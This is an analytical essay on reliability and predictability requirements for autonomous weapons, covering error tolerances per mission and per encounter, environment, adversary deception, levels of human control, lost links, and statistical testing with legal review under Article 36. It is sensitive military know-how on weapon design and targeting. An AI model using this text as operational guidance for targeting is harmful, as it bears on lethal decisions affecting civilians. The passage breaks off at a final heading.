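*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* uses a rifle to show why a single score from 0 to 1 can't describe a weapon's reliability. Even if "reliable" means only that the rifle doesn't jam, it may jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. An average across all four would mislead a soldier about how often the rifle jams in any one of them.

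How much an average error rate misleads an operator depends on whether the errors follow a pattern and whether the operator knows it. Suppose three weapons would each make one wrong strike per 1,000 missions if flown in all weather, in a region where it snows on one mission in 50. Weapon A errs at random. Weapons B and C err only in snow, where they make a wrong strike on one mission in 20. B's operator knows this and doesn't fly it in snow, but nobody has noticed the pattern in C.

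| Weapon | When it errs | Average without precautions | Expected wrong strikes in a snowy week with 20 planned missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At random | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| B | Only in snow, and the operator knows | 1 in 1,000 | 0, because it does not fly |
| C | Only in snow, and nobody knows | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

Weapon B is the best of the three, although it is useless in snow. Random errors are worse than errors the operator can avoid, but better than errors with a hidden pattern, because their average holds from week to week and the commander can weigh it before each attack. The requirement should set a tolerance for the worst conditions in which the operator may use the weapon, and rule out any conditions in which the weapon exceeds it. All three weapons would rank equally under a tolerance set only for the average. The enemy may discover that B stays on the ground when it snows,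 but the force would only lose a military opportunity, and no civilians would be put at risk.

Missiles that home in on radar transmitters resemble weapon B. According to the same article, they generally lock on to the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot tell civilian sources from military ones. The article calls the result "predictable misbehavior", because when a missile hits a civilian transmitter, its users should have expected it, and whoever fired it there is at fault. This is right about blame, but it assumes that the users knew the rule. Often nobody knows the rule that a learned recognition program follows, so everyone may believe a weapon is like A when it is like C.

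### Attempts to score predictability

Some researchers have tried to express a person's control over an autonomous system as one number, with predictability as an ingredient. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score cyber weapons, meaning programs that a state releases to choose and attack computer systems without approval of each attack. They rate from 0 to 1 how well the state understands the weapon, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. The rating for prediction is 0 if the state cannot see how the weapon selects its targets, and 1 if it can list the possible targets in advance. The total score is a weighted average:

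0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The weapon must then reach a threshold that rises with the probability that its target is civilian. The threshold is 0.875 at a probability of 0.85, and 0.98 for wholly civilian targets. Nayak and colleagues state that the weights and the threshold's parameters are illustrative and not fitted to data.

An average lets a high rating in one area make up for a low rating in another. Nayak and colleagues point out that a weapon rated 0.60 for override and perfect elsewhere would score 0.88 overall and pass, although their own standard for override is about 0.93. A weapon could likewise pass with a rating of just over 0.5 for prediction if its other ratings were perfect. They therefore also require each rating to meet its own minimum. That is the right remedy, but the total adds little after these separate checks.

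Nayak and colleagues rightly warn that passing the threshold does not certify compliance. A weapon with perfect ratings would score 1 and pass even against a hospital's computers, although the law generally forbids attacking a hospital however good the attacker's control is.

Their results are more convincing about bad weapons than about good ones. All eleven real operations they scored fell between 0.19 and 0.66, far below the 0.875 threshold. The only system to pass was an imaginary, well-governed defensive one, at 0.91. When three copies of a language model rated the same cases without seeing these scores, they put the imaginary system at 0.80 to 0.82, so it failed. The three copies agreed closely, which suggests that the rating instructions are clear but does not show that the weights are right.

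Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a related quantity, the share of an outcome that a human causes when working with an automated system. They use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits, and find that this share is often low even when people perform major functions. Their model assumes that the system's statistical behaviour stays constant and that the analyst knows the characteristics of both the human and the machine, but neither assumption is safe in a war.

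Setting a separate tolerance for each named outcome avoids a problem with scoring predictability in bits, which measures how uncertain an operator is about what the weapon will do. Such a score would mostly reflect behaviours that don't matter. If an aircraft picks one of forty harmless routes at random, the operator's uncertainty is about 5.3 bits. A 1 in 1,000 chance that it will strike an ambulance adds only about 0.011 bits. The designer could therefore greatly improve the score by fixing the route, without reducing the risk to the ambulance.

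### The case against numbers

A figure such as 0.00005 looks like a measurement, but it is a political choice (one in 1,000) divided by an estimate (20 encounters). If the estimate is wrong by a factor of two, so is the figure. This is a problem with how the figure is presented. Writing it as "about one in 20,000, assuming 20 encounters" is more honest, because anyone who doubts the assumption can redo the calculation.

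A more serious worry is that people will treat a tolerance as a quota. An officer whose weapon has flown 900 missions without a wrong strike might conclude that there is room to loosen its settings. Armed forces already attach numbers to civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models in military decision-making, takes its thresholds for acceptable harm from the "non-combatant casualty value", a concept in US military practice. A figure that began as a software setting may also come to be seen as what the law permits. This risk is real, since *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* finds that IHL is already evolving as armed forces adopt AI.

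A tolerance covers only mistakes that nobody could feasibly have prevented in the particular case. It does not permit striking a person or object that the operator knows is protected, and the duty to reduce harm further still applies when the error rate is within the tolerance. The ICRC points out that, in case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that people, and objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, are civilian. A designer who tuned the software to fire at vehicles of doubtful status until it reached one wrong strike in 1,000 missions would therefore be helping to break the law while meeting the tolerance. The requirement can forbid this by stating that the weapon must hold fire in doubtful cases, however few wrong strikes it has made.

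A weapon whose identification of targets is required only to be "sufficiently" predictable still strikes protected people at some rate, but no one has had to state or defend that rate. If the requirement is a number, such as one wrong strike in 1,000 missions, a minister who approves 5,000 missions a year knowingly accepts about five wrong strikes a year, and parliament can ask the minister to justify them.

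A numerical tolerance is no use where nobody can say what counts as an error. The ICRC argues that deciding whether a person is protected requires judgements that "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values". A tolerance still works for most vehicles, because people can examine the vehicle afterwards and establish whether it was a launcher or a coach. It doesn't work for surrender, because states disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium treat as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. Testers could count how often the software agreed with one army's reading of the gesture, but a high score would be weak evidence that the weapon spares people who are trying to surrender. The requirement should therefore restrict the weapon to targets that cannot surrender, such as missiles and unoccupied launchers, instead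 of setting a tolerance for recognising surrender.

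## Adjusting the requirement to the operating situation

The figure of one error in 20,000 encounters applies to aircraft that meet about 20 protected people or objects on each mission. The same aircraft would meet far more of them over a town and almost none over the open sea. Holland Michel asks what level of predictability is appropriate "in any given instance of use". The answer depends most on the environment, the adversary, the form of human control and how critical the mission is.

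UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides a large set of cases on which to try this out. It describes fictional battles in which a force might use an autonomous weapon. Each scenario includes favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of variables such as visibility, civilian traffic and jamming. The compendium leaves out legal conclusions so that governments can apply their own rules.

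### The environment

Suppose the tolerance stays at one wrong strike in 1,000 missions. If the weapon encounters 200 protected people or objects per mission, the allowed error rate per encounter is 0.001 / 200 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000. If it encounters 0.1 per mission on average, the allowed rate is 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01, or one in 100. A program that just meets the second requirement has an error rate 2,000 times too high for the first.

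An average of 0.1 might mean that a fishing boat turns up on one mission in ten. On that mission the weapon has a one in 100 chance of striking the boat, ten times the tolerance. This is acceptable only if nobody can tell beforehand which missions those will be, so the calculation should use what the commander knows on the day. If the commander learns that a ferry will cross the area that afternoon, the seasonal average no longer applies, and the allowed error falls to one in 1,000.

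The environment also changes how often the weapon errs, and the weapon is often least predictable in the places that require the most predictability. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons built on modern AI may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. A town has more people, smoke, shadow and wreckage than farmland does. If a weapon meets ten times as many protected objects there and errs three times as often on each, the risk rises thirtyfold.

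Some critics go further and argue that a weapon attacking without supervision in an "unstructured environment" is not under meaningful human control at all, because it cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adapt when morally relevant features change (*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2021). This is persuasive for a town but weaker for an empty desert, where few morally relevant features can change even though the environment is unstructured in the sense that nobody has mapped every dune. The number of such changes the commander should expect, and how fast they come, matter more than whether the environment is unstructured.

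### The adversary

Tests usually measure a weapon's error rate when nobody is trying to cause errors, so that rate may be a poor guide to how often the weapon will err against an enemy who uses decoys or false signals.

In one of the UNIDIR scenarios, a mobile air-defence missile unit hides among the residential blocks of a large city. It moves often, transmits only briefly and imitates civilian communication signals. A narrow target profile would miss the unit, and a broad one would take in rooftop antennas and broadcasting equipment on overlapping frequencies. The enemy's deception therefore raises the risk to civilians even if its only aim is to protect the missiles. A requirement should set the error tolerance for the kinds of deception the enemy can be expected to use, and keep the weapon out of any area where its error rate against that deception is unknown.

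If a weaker adversary cannot jam radio links, the operator can rely more on a stop command. But the fighters of an armed group often wear no uniform and drive ordinary pick-up trucks, which makes them harder to identify. The adversary's poor electronics do not justify accepting a higher risk of striking a civilian truck.

### Levels of human control

Supervision may lower the requirement, depending on how many of the weapon's mistakes the operator catches. Over the farmland, the chance of a wrong strike must stay below one in 20,000 encounters. If the operator stops nine out of ten wrong attacks, the software can err ten times as often, or once in 2,000 encounters. If the operator stops only one in ten, the software can err about once in 18,000, which is nearly as strict as the limit without supervision.

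Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* sets out five levels of control, graded by how much they leave to the person, and Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt them in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of these weapons, and Amoroso and Tamburrini are members. The last column of the table adds what each level implies for predictability.

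| Level | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini | What the person must be able to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default | Where the munition will land and what it will damage |
| 2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate | Default | What kinds of object the program lists wrongly |
| 3. A program selects and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible for targets known in advance, or in structured settings once a person has confirmed that no civilians are there | How often the program proposes a wrong target, and how often people approve it anyway |
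| 4. A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Unacceptable | Possible when defending occupied sites or vehicles | Everything the weapon may do before the person can react |
| 5. A program selects and attacks with no further involvement | Unacceptable | Incompatible with meaningful control | Everything that bears on the attack's effects, before activation |

Only levels 4 and 5 are autonomous weapons on the usual definition, so Sharkey would rule out the whole category. He draws on psychology to argue that people under time pressure fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, in which they suppress doubt, accept what a computer suggests and ignore missing evidence. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for an enemy, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. Sharkey cites an experiment by Cummings in which operators used an interface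 to supervise Tomahawk missiles in flight. Those who only approved the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong. He also argues that requiring operators to veto attacks quickly led the Patriot missile system to destroy a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew.

This evidence about people is a good reason to give a hurried veto little credit, but it does not show that a weapon needs the veto. When a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles over open water, the crew can accept it because they know what it will do if nobody intervenes. A level 4 weapon should be judged as if it were at level 5, with credit only for the share of mistakes that operators have been shown to stop at the speed of the real task. This rule would still allow the ship's gun, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do.

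Their scheme starts from a strict default, levels 1 and 2, and allows exceptions only through internationally agreed "if-then" rules. The "if" covers the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" sets the level of control. They object to a single formula for every weapon because it is either too permissive or too restrictive. They consider the Dutch approach too permissive because it places human control mainly in planning, which helps little when the weapon pursues targets that appear after launch. Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming always raise the required level of control, because they may make the weapon less predictable.

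Human control can partly substitute for predictability, as that last rule assumes. But Amoroso and Tamburrini also want human control to secure accountability and to keep decisions about life and property with a moral agent. A perfectly predictable weapon at level 5 would still fail their test, so their levels of control do not translate simply into required levels of predictability.

More supervision can also make a weapon easier to attack. Hepworth and colleagues point out that continual observation and the need for immediate intervention give an adversary more openings for electronic warfare. A force that relies on an operator to catch errors has to protect the link between operator and weapon, and it loses more when that link fails than a force that relies on fixed limits.

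### When the link fails or the situation changes

Once the link fails, the operator can no longer stop mistakes. If the software is allowed to err once in 2,000 encounters only because an operator catches nine errors in ten, continuing without the operator makes a wrong strike ten times as likely as the tolerance allows. The weapon must therefore hold fire when it loses contact, unless its software alone errs no more than once in 20,000 encounters.

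In some places, the operating situation determines whether a weapon may fire. In a UNIDIR scenario about a command post inside a hydroelectric facility, any strike in the restricted zone around the site needs prior authorisation. A weapon that has lost contact cannot obtain it, so it must not fire there, however good its software is.

A working link does not help if nobody has new information to send. Sharkey wants commanders to be able to perceive and react to changes since they planned the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise the Dutch approach out of a similar worry, and several of the UNIDIR scenarios raise it as the legal question of how anyone can ensure that a proportionality assessment is still valid immediately before each strike.

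One way to adjust the requirement is to give the commander's assessment of the area an expiry time. Suppose a commander confirms at launch that no civilians are in an area, and that in any ten minutes there is a 2 per cent chance that some will enter. After a two-hour flight, or twelve such periods, the chance that the area is still empty is 0.98^12, about 78 per cent. A commander who accepts at most a 5 per cent chance that civilians have entered has 20 minutes, after which the chance is about 4 per cent. Each new confirmation that the area is empty restarts the 20 minutes. If jamming prevents a new confirmation, the weapon stops attacking when the time runs out.

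The calculation holds only if people arrive at a steady rate. If the enemy starts shelling the next village, hundreds of families may take the road at once. The commander should name such events in advance and treat them as ending the authorisation. If the weapon cannot detect such an event and nobody could alert it, the authorisation must expire soon enough that one is unlikely to happen first.

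According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the Geneva text's references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. An expiry time is consistent with that position, since nobody has to supervise the weapon between one look and the next.

### Limits in place of prediction

Engineers can lower the chance of error in each encounter, and the commander can often reduce the number of encounters by limiting targets, area, duration and strikes. These limits can make the weapon's effects foreseeable even when its individual choices are not, as the GGE on LAWS recognised in its December 2025 text.

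A limit on area protects civilians most when it excludes the places where they are concentrated. Suppose a weapon on a long patrol over farmland would encounter 200 protected people or objects, 180 of them in a strip along one road, and the strip covers 5 per cent of the area. Halving the patrol area at random would leave about 100 encounters on average. Excluding the strip would leave 20, and the allowed error rate would rise from one in 200,000 encounters to one in 20,000. However, the weapon could not attack launchers in the strip, and an enemy who works out the rule will keep them there.

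Shortening a flight also reduces encounters, roughly in proportion if traffic is steady. Capping the number of strikes limits the damage from a hidden fault, though it does not make any single strike more likely to be right. If an aircraft mistakes minibuses for launchers but carries only two missiles, it can hit at most two minibuses.

Commanders can also keep people away from the weapon. In a UNIDIR scenario set in a forest, Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon could block a route as a properly marked minefield does. Signs and fences would reduce encounters only with people who see them and have another way to go. The hardest encounters would remain, since the forest has isolated settlements whose residents move about irregularly, and the sensors have picked up a group carrying long objects that nobody can identify.

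In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It reasoned that a civilian bus may carry troops for a day and return to civilian service before the weapon strikes it, whereas a tank remains a military object. The December text would have restricted use to "military objects", and the ICRC regretted that the July draft had dropped the restriction.

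With this limit, the operator does not have to foresee such changes, but the software can still mistake a coach for a launcher, and people standing next to a real launcher are not protected. The missile unit in the city is military by nature and is still among the hardest targets in the compendium. The limit also rules out attacks on supply trucks and on pick-ups with machine guns on the back, which might leave little to attack when fighting an armed group. That is a fair reason to allow exceptions where a person selects the vehicle, but not to let a weapon search for pick-up trucks by itself.

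Limits stop working when the target and civilians are in the same place. In UNIDIR's town scenario, a command post occupies one of three adjacent blocks of flats, with infantry on the middle floors and possibly civilians below them. No boundary on a map can separate the command post from any civilians in the building. The commander would have to predict which floor the weapon would hit and what would then happen to the building.

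### Four situations compared

The table below applies the same tolerance, a wrong strike on at most one mission in 1,000, to four situations. The numbers of encounters are illustrative. The last two columns use conditions from UNIDIR's scenarios, but the entries are not UNIDIR's.

| | Ship's missile defence, open sea | Munition seeking military radars | Long patrol, mixed rural area | Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
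| **Protected encounters per mission** | 0.1 | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| **Allowed error per encounter** | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| **Identifying** | Speed and course exclude most other objects; airliners need their own, far stricter tolerance | Responds only to listed signals; the user knows which civilian transmitters resemble them | Predictable for each common type of vehicle, in dust, dusk and rain | Would have to sort people floor by floor; no credible tolerance |
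| **Selecting** | Any incoming missile, the most urgent first | Any listed radar in the area | Only vehicles that are military by nature | A person chooses each target |
| **Engaging** | Debris falls into the sea | The user must know what stands beside the antenna | Holds fire when traffic is near | A person judges each strike, including collapse and fire |
| **Number of strikes** | As many as there are incoming missiles | One per munition | A low cap, then a new authorisation | One at a time |
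| **Area and time** | Around the ship, for minutes | An area with few civilian transmitters | Short stages, each with an expiry time | A single building, for as long as someone can see it |
| **Stop command** | Ends the firing, but too slow to save one aircraft | Works until the final dive | Must work until shortly before impact | Must work until shortly before impact |
| **Lost link** | Hardly matters, since the crew is on board | Continues to its time limit, then disables itself | Holds fire when the last confirmed view expires | Holds fire at once |
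| **Navigation** | None | Free inside the area | Must avoid villages | A crash can kill people, so the route must be known |

The ship's predictability requirement is low because of the sea around it. UNIDIR describes a similar case on land, in which fast drones approach an airbase. The defenders have the same short time to decide, but in the adverse version they shoot over densely populated districts, where debris and failed interceptors would fall on people. Even if the gun and its targets were much the same as at sea, the operator would have to predict where each engagement would take place.

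A tolerance of one in 100 would also be far too lax for an airliner, because one mistake could kill 300 people. Instead of a single tolerance for all "protected objects", the requirement should set a stricter one for any object whose loss would be a catastrophe.

The figure required of the radar munition depends heavily on the area. Over a front line with two civilian transmitters, the munition could meet its figure. In the city with the hidden missile unit, it would encounter so many civilian transmitters that its required figure would approach the town's.

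The rural column's restriction to vehicles leaves out most of what UNIDIR's road scenario requires. In that scenario, a force guards a road for a supply convoy and may attack only enemy infantry that pose an "immediate threat" to the route, while civilian cars crowd a bend in the road. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask how such a threat would be defined for the weapon and measured. Without an agreed answer, nobody could count the weapon's errors, so an error tolerance would mean little. A person should therefore decide whether infantry pose an immediate threat.

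A requirement of one error in two million effectively rules out autonomous target selection in the town. A force could still use software to find possible targets, but a person would have to choose each one with time to think, as at Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels 1 and 2.

### Urgent and important missions

People disagree about whether a more important mission should raise or lower the predictability requirement. It seems natural to demand more of a weapon when more is at stake, but commanders may feel that a vital mission justifies a weapon they would otherwise reject. Both views are partly right because a weapon can go wrong in different ways.

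High military value makes it worse to miss the target. If a ship's gun lets one missile through, 200 sailors may die, so the tolerance for misses should be stricter on a critical mission. Under the rule of proportionality, a greater military advantage can also justify more incidental harm near a real target. But striking a coach by mistake brings no military advantage, so the tolerance for that mistake should stay the same, however valuable the launcher the weapon was searching for.

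A target's danger is a weak reason to accept more doubt before firing, even though holding fire over a little doubt will sometimes let a very dangerous target escape. In UNIDIR's convoy scenario, one commercial vehicle carries special munitions or air-defence parts, but nobody knows which vehicle, and civilian vehicles have mixed in with the convoy. If three vehicles fit the description equally well, an attack on one of them has a one in three chance of hitting the cargo. The commander therefore cannot count the full value of the cargo in favour of the attack, and has a two in three chance of hitting a vehicle that may have no military role.

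The law requires "feasible" precautions, and less is feasible in 20 seconds than in two hours. A shortage of time can therefore excuse a commander from some checks, but it does not make the weapon's behaviour any easier to foresee. Whoever writes the requirement for a weapon that must act within seconds should assume that the commander will not make those checks and set the tolerance accordingly.

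Delay does not always help civilians either. The convoy is heading for a more populated part of the corridor, so an attack at the canal bridge might harm fewer people than one an hour later. This is a reason to attack early with a weapon that meets the requirement. If the available autonomous weapon doesn't meet it, the commander has to use another weapon or let the convoy go.

### Whether "it depends" empties the standard

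A critic can object that if the required degree of predictability varies with so many circumstances, no standard is left, because a force could always describe its own situation as one that demands little. Campaigners have met a similar complaint about the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 (2016) answered that critics who focus on the vagueness of "meaningful" miss the point, since "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. It added that the word marks a space for negotiation.

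That is a reasonable answer in a negotiation, but it doesn't help someone who has to approve a weapon. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of Holland Michel's study, listed how to measure and enforce appropriate thresholds among the things that were unclear.

A rule can depend on circumstances and still constrain commanders. The law already requires them to judge, from the facts they have, whether civilian harm is "excessive" and whether a precaution is "feasible". These words leave room for abuse, so a better standard would combine a fixed minimum with presumptions that hold unless someone produces evidence against them.

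The minimum could come from the draft prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. In every situation, the operator must be able to foresee the facts on which the attack's lawfulness depends, the target profile must not change in flight, and someone must have set a tolerance for each serious mistake. Even in a desert, a force that cannot meet this minimum may not use the weapon.

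The presumptions then cover what varies:

- **If the commander does not know which conditions will apply, the adverse ones do.** UNIDIR's "uncertain" version of a variable counts as the adverse version.
- **If civilians are likely to be in the area, a person selects each target.**
- **The weapon attacks only objects that are military by nature.**
- **Supervision earns no credit** unless trials at realistic speed show how many mistakes operators stop, and the link is likely to hold.
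- **If nobody has measured the weapon's errors in the expected conditions, it stays out of them.**

Anyone who wants to depart from a presumption has to give the evidence in writing, under their own name, before the attack. Otherwise the presumption stands. A ship's crew could easily justify departing from the presumption about civilians by pointing to an empty radar picture, but the commander in the town could not.

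Officials who want a weapon may accept thin evidence for overturning a presumption. Amoroso and Tamburrini guard against this by requiring international agreement on every exception. That would be safer, but the Geneva group decides by consensus and has not agreed even on the word "predictable". A state can adopt and publish presumptions on its own, and others can then point out where it has made them too easy to overturn. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that in UNIDIR's earlier consultations, states were not ready to settle on one interpretation of the law but were significantly interested in concrete compliance measures. Presumptions would suit such states, because governments that disagree about whether a machine may ever verify a target could still agree to keep it out of conditions in which nobody has tested it.

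## Testing whether the requirement is met

A force can keep a weapon out of untested conditions only if it knows what the tests covered and how much they proved. Testers first turn the requirement into claims and define the conditions in which each should hold. They then run trials in simulation and in the field, try the weapon outside the stated conditions, and record what they still don't know. Lawyers review the result before the force adopts the weapon.

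### Claims that a trial could refute

The statement "the aircraft identify launchers predictably" is too vague for any test result to contradict. For the two aircraft over farmland, a testable claim would be: "In daylight and dry weather, the software treats a protected vehicle as a launcher in at most one encounter in 20,000, and testers are 95 per cent confident of this." This claim includes the wrong outcome, the conditions, the tolerance (which follows from the mission's 20 encounters) and the confidence level.

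Testers also have to decide what counts as an encounter. If a camera takes thirty pictures a second, a coach that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 pictures but counts as only one encounter. Someone has to know, without relying on the software, that the object was a coach.

For behaviours that only have to stay within bounds, testers need a different kind of claim, such as "no input makes the shot counter permit a third missile", which they can check exhaustively. To test whether navigation can vary freely, they can send the aircraft along many routes past the same vehicles and see whether the identification errors change.

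Counting errors measures reliability. To measure predictability, testers can write down the error rate they expect in each condition before they run the trial. If they expect one error in 1,000 at dusk and find one in 50, they have misunderstood the weapon, and they have less reason to trust their forecasts for conditions they cannot test. The same is true if the weapon makes far fewer errors than they expected.

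### The conditions covered

The list of conditions should include anything that could plausibly change the weapon's behaviour: light, weather, terrain, the kinds of vehicle present, enemy deception and the state of the radio link. Each condition needs a limit that an operator can check on the day of use, such as "visibility above five kilometres" instead of "good weather". Four kinds of light, five of weather and six of terrain already make 120 combinations, without counting vehicles or decoys.

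### How many trials

If a weapon has a chance *p* of failing in each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can reject with 95 per cent confidence any failure rate that makes this chance less than 5 per cent. For small *p*, the cutoff is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100, but not that it is zero.

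The table applies the rule to three of the situations compared earlier, all with a tolerance of one wrong strike in 1,000 missions.

| Situation | Protected encounters per mission | Allowed error per encounter | Failure-free encounters needed | Missions that would supply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence, open sea | 0.1 | 0.01 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Two aircraft over farmland | 20 | 0.00005 | 60,000 | 3,000 |
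| Long patrol, mixed rural area | 200 | 0.000005 | 600,000 | 3,000 |

The number of missions is always 3,000 (3 / 0.001) because it depends only on the tolerance per mission. Testers can go faster by staging encounters, for instance by driving vehicles past the aircraft's sensors. At one encounter every two minutes, 300 encounters take ten hours, 60,000 take about one working year, and 600,000 take about ten.

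Good weapons can also fail this test. A weapon with an error rate of exactly one in 20,000 encounters would pass only about one time in twenty, and one with a quarter of that error rate would still fail slightly more often than not. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a weapon must have an error rate nearly 60 times lower than the tolerance. Testers can reduce the risk of failing a good weapon by allowing one failure in about 95,000 encounters, or two in about 126,000, but they must choose the rule before they start. A team that keeps adding trials until the weapon passes will eventually approve weapons that should fail.

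The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the mission. If 60,000 encounters involve only 40 models of vehicle, they provide little evidence about other models. Even if the testers drew the 40 models at random and the software never misidentified any of them, it could still misidentify up to about 7 per cent of all models.

Software can also pass overall while performing badly in one combination of conditions. If the testers spread 60,000 encounters evenly over the 120 combinations, each gets 500, and 500 trials without an error show only that the error rate in that combination is probably below one in 170. Software whose error rate in rain at dusk was 100 times the tolerance would still pass those 500 trials about one time in twelve. The testers should therefore run more of the trials in the combinations in which the weapon will fly most or seems most likely to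 err.

### When nobody can run enough trials

Restricting how the weapon is used is the most dependable way to reduce the number of trials. Keeping the long patrol away from the one road where most civilians travel cut its encounters from 200 to 20, and so cuts the trials needed from 600,000 to 60,000.

Simulation can easily supply large numbers of encounters, but testers have to show that the simulated results match real ones. If they staged 500 of the simulated encounters in the field and the results agreed every time, the rule of three implies that the two could still disagree in up to one encounter in 170, which is 120 times the tolerance. Simulation alone therefore cannot show that the weapon meets the tolerance. It is better at finding failures, because testers can vary the sun, dust and traffic in thousands of ways overnight and then stage the worst cases in the field.

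Structured evidence, which engineers often call a safety case, divides a claim into parts that are easier to test. Suppose the aircraft may fire only if a separate sensor also indicates a launcher. If the software errs at most once in 2,000 encounters, and the sensor misses at most one in ten of those errors, the pair errs at most once in 20,000. For 95 per cent confidence in the combined figure, testers need about 7,400 failure-free trials of the software and 37 of the sensor, instead of 60,000 of the pair. But the 37 trials must use objects that already fool the software, because the sensor's performance on other objects doesn't show how often it would catch those errors. Finding 37 such objects that resemble those the aircraft would meet on a mission may be the hardest part.

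If none of this produces enough evidence, the force should not field the weapon for that use. It may still be able to field the same weapon over the sea, or with a person selecting each target.

### Why good results may not carry over

Even a large set of honestly run trials may not predict what the weapon will do elsewhere. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. The recognition programs of the time were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, although the task was the same and nobody had tried to make the programs fail. Programs have improved greatly since then, but a drop a thousandth of that size would still exceed a tolerance of one in 20,000.

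Learned software also makes it harder to infer how a weapon will perform in conditions between those tested. If a gun's mechanism works at 0°C and 20°C, engineers can reasonably assume that it works at 10°C. Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and former officer, told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that relatively small changes in a statistical AI system's inputs can produce substantially different outputs (Defense News, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). A learned system's success in light rain and heavy rain is therefore weaker evidence that it will succeed in moderate rain.

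The rule of three describes objects that turn up by chance, so it does not cover an enemy who is trying to deceive the weapon. If one vehicle in 20,000 happens to fool the software, ordinary traffic will seldom include it, but an enemy who discovers it can copy it. Trials with ordinary traffic cannot measure this risk, however many are run. Testers can appoint a team to try to deceive the weapon and report how long the team worked, what it knew and what it found. This shows how hard the weapon is to deceive, but not how often an enemy will deceive it.

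Rare events seldom appear in ordinary trials. A flood evacuation that happens on one mission in 1,000 would turn up about three times in 3,000 missions, and three trials without a failure are compatible with an error rate as high as 63 per cent. Testers should stage such events deliberately, though they can stage only those that someone has thought of. Simulations have the same limit. If nobody modelled white minibuses from above, testers could run a million simulated missions without discovering that the software mistakes them for launchers. This is a better reason to require "representative" simulations than any given in the Geneva dispute over the word.

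UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) lists other causes of failure that a controlled trial may leave out, such as an environment that changes after launch. Drawing on Perrow's idea of normal accidents, it argues that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that what happens in one part directly affects the next with no slack between them. Its examples include Chernobyl and the loss of two space shuttles, which happened despite careful design and multiple back-ups. "Inevitable" seems too strong for a simple gun on a ship, but for a fleet of networked aircraft the argument is a good reason to test the whole system, including its links and crews, as well as each part.

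Trials outside the stated conditions help with some of these problems because they can show how the weapon fails, including whether errors rise gradually or suddenly and whether the weapon detects the change and holds fire. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in American national security, makes a similar distinction between reliability, defined as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness, defined as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. It requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not list "predictable". The omission matters because a weapon that always fails in snow is predictable but not robust.

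### The record and the legal review

The test record should state which software version was tested, the number of trials and failures in each condition, and the highest error rate consistent with those counts. It should also state where simulation and field trials disagreed, any ways the deception team found to fool the weapon, and which conditions were not tested. Untested conditions should be marked explicitly, because a reader could mistake a blank for a pass.

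Lawyers need this record for the review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Approval can therefore vary with the place, as the weapon's predictability does. The reviewers can approve the two aircraft over farmland in dry daylight, prohibit them over towns, and withhold approval over snow until the aircraft have been tested there. But their approval cannot replace the commander's judgement of a particular attack.

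The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of weapons against drones. Under the memo, legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to read a complete record, but not to notice a gap, ask for more trials and wait for the results, so the deadline is reasonable only if "required information" includes the untested conditions. Hegseth reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

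### What the American directive requires

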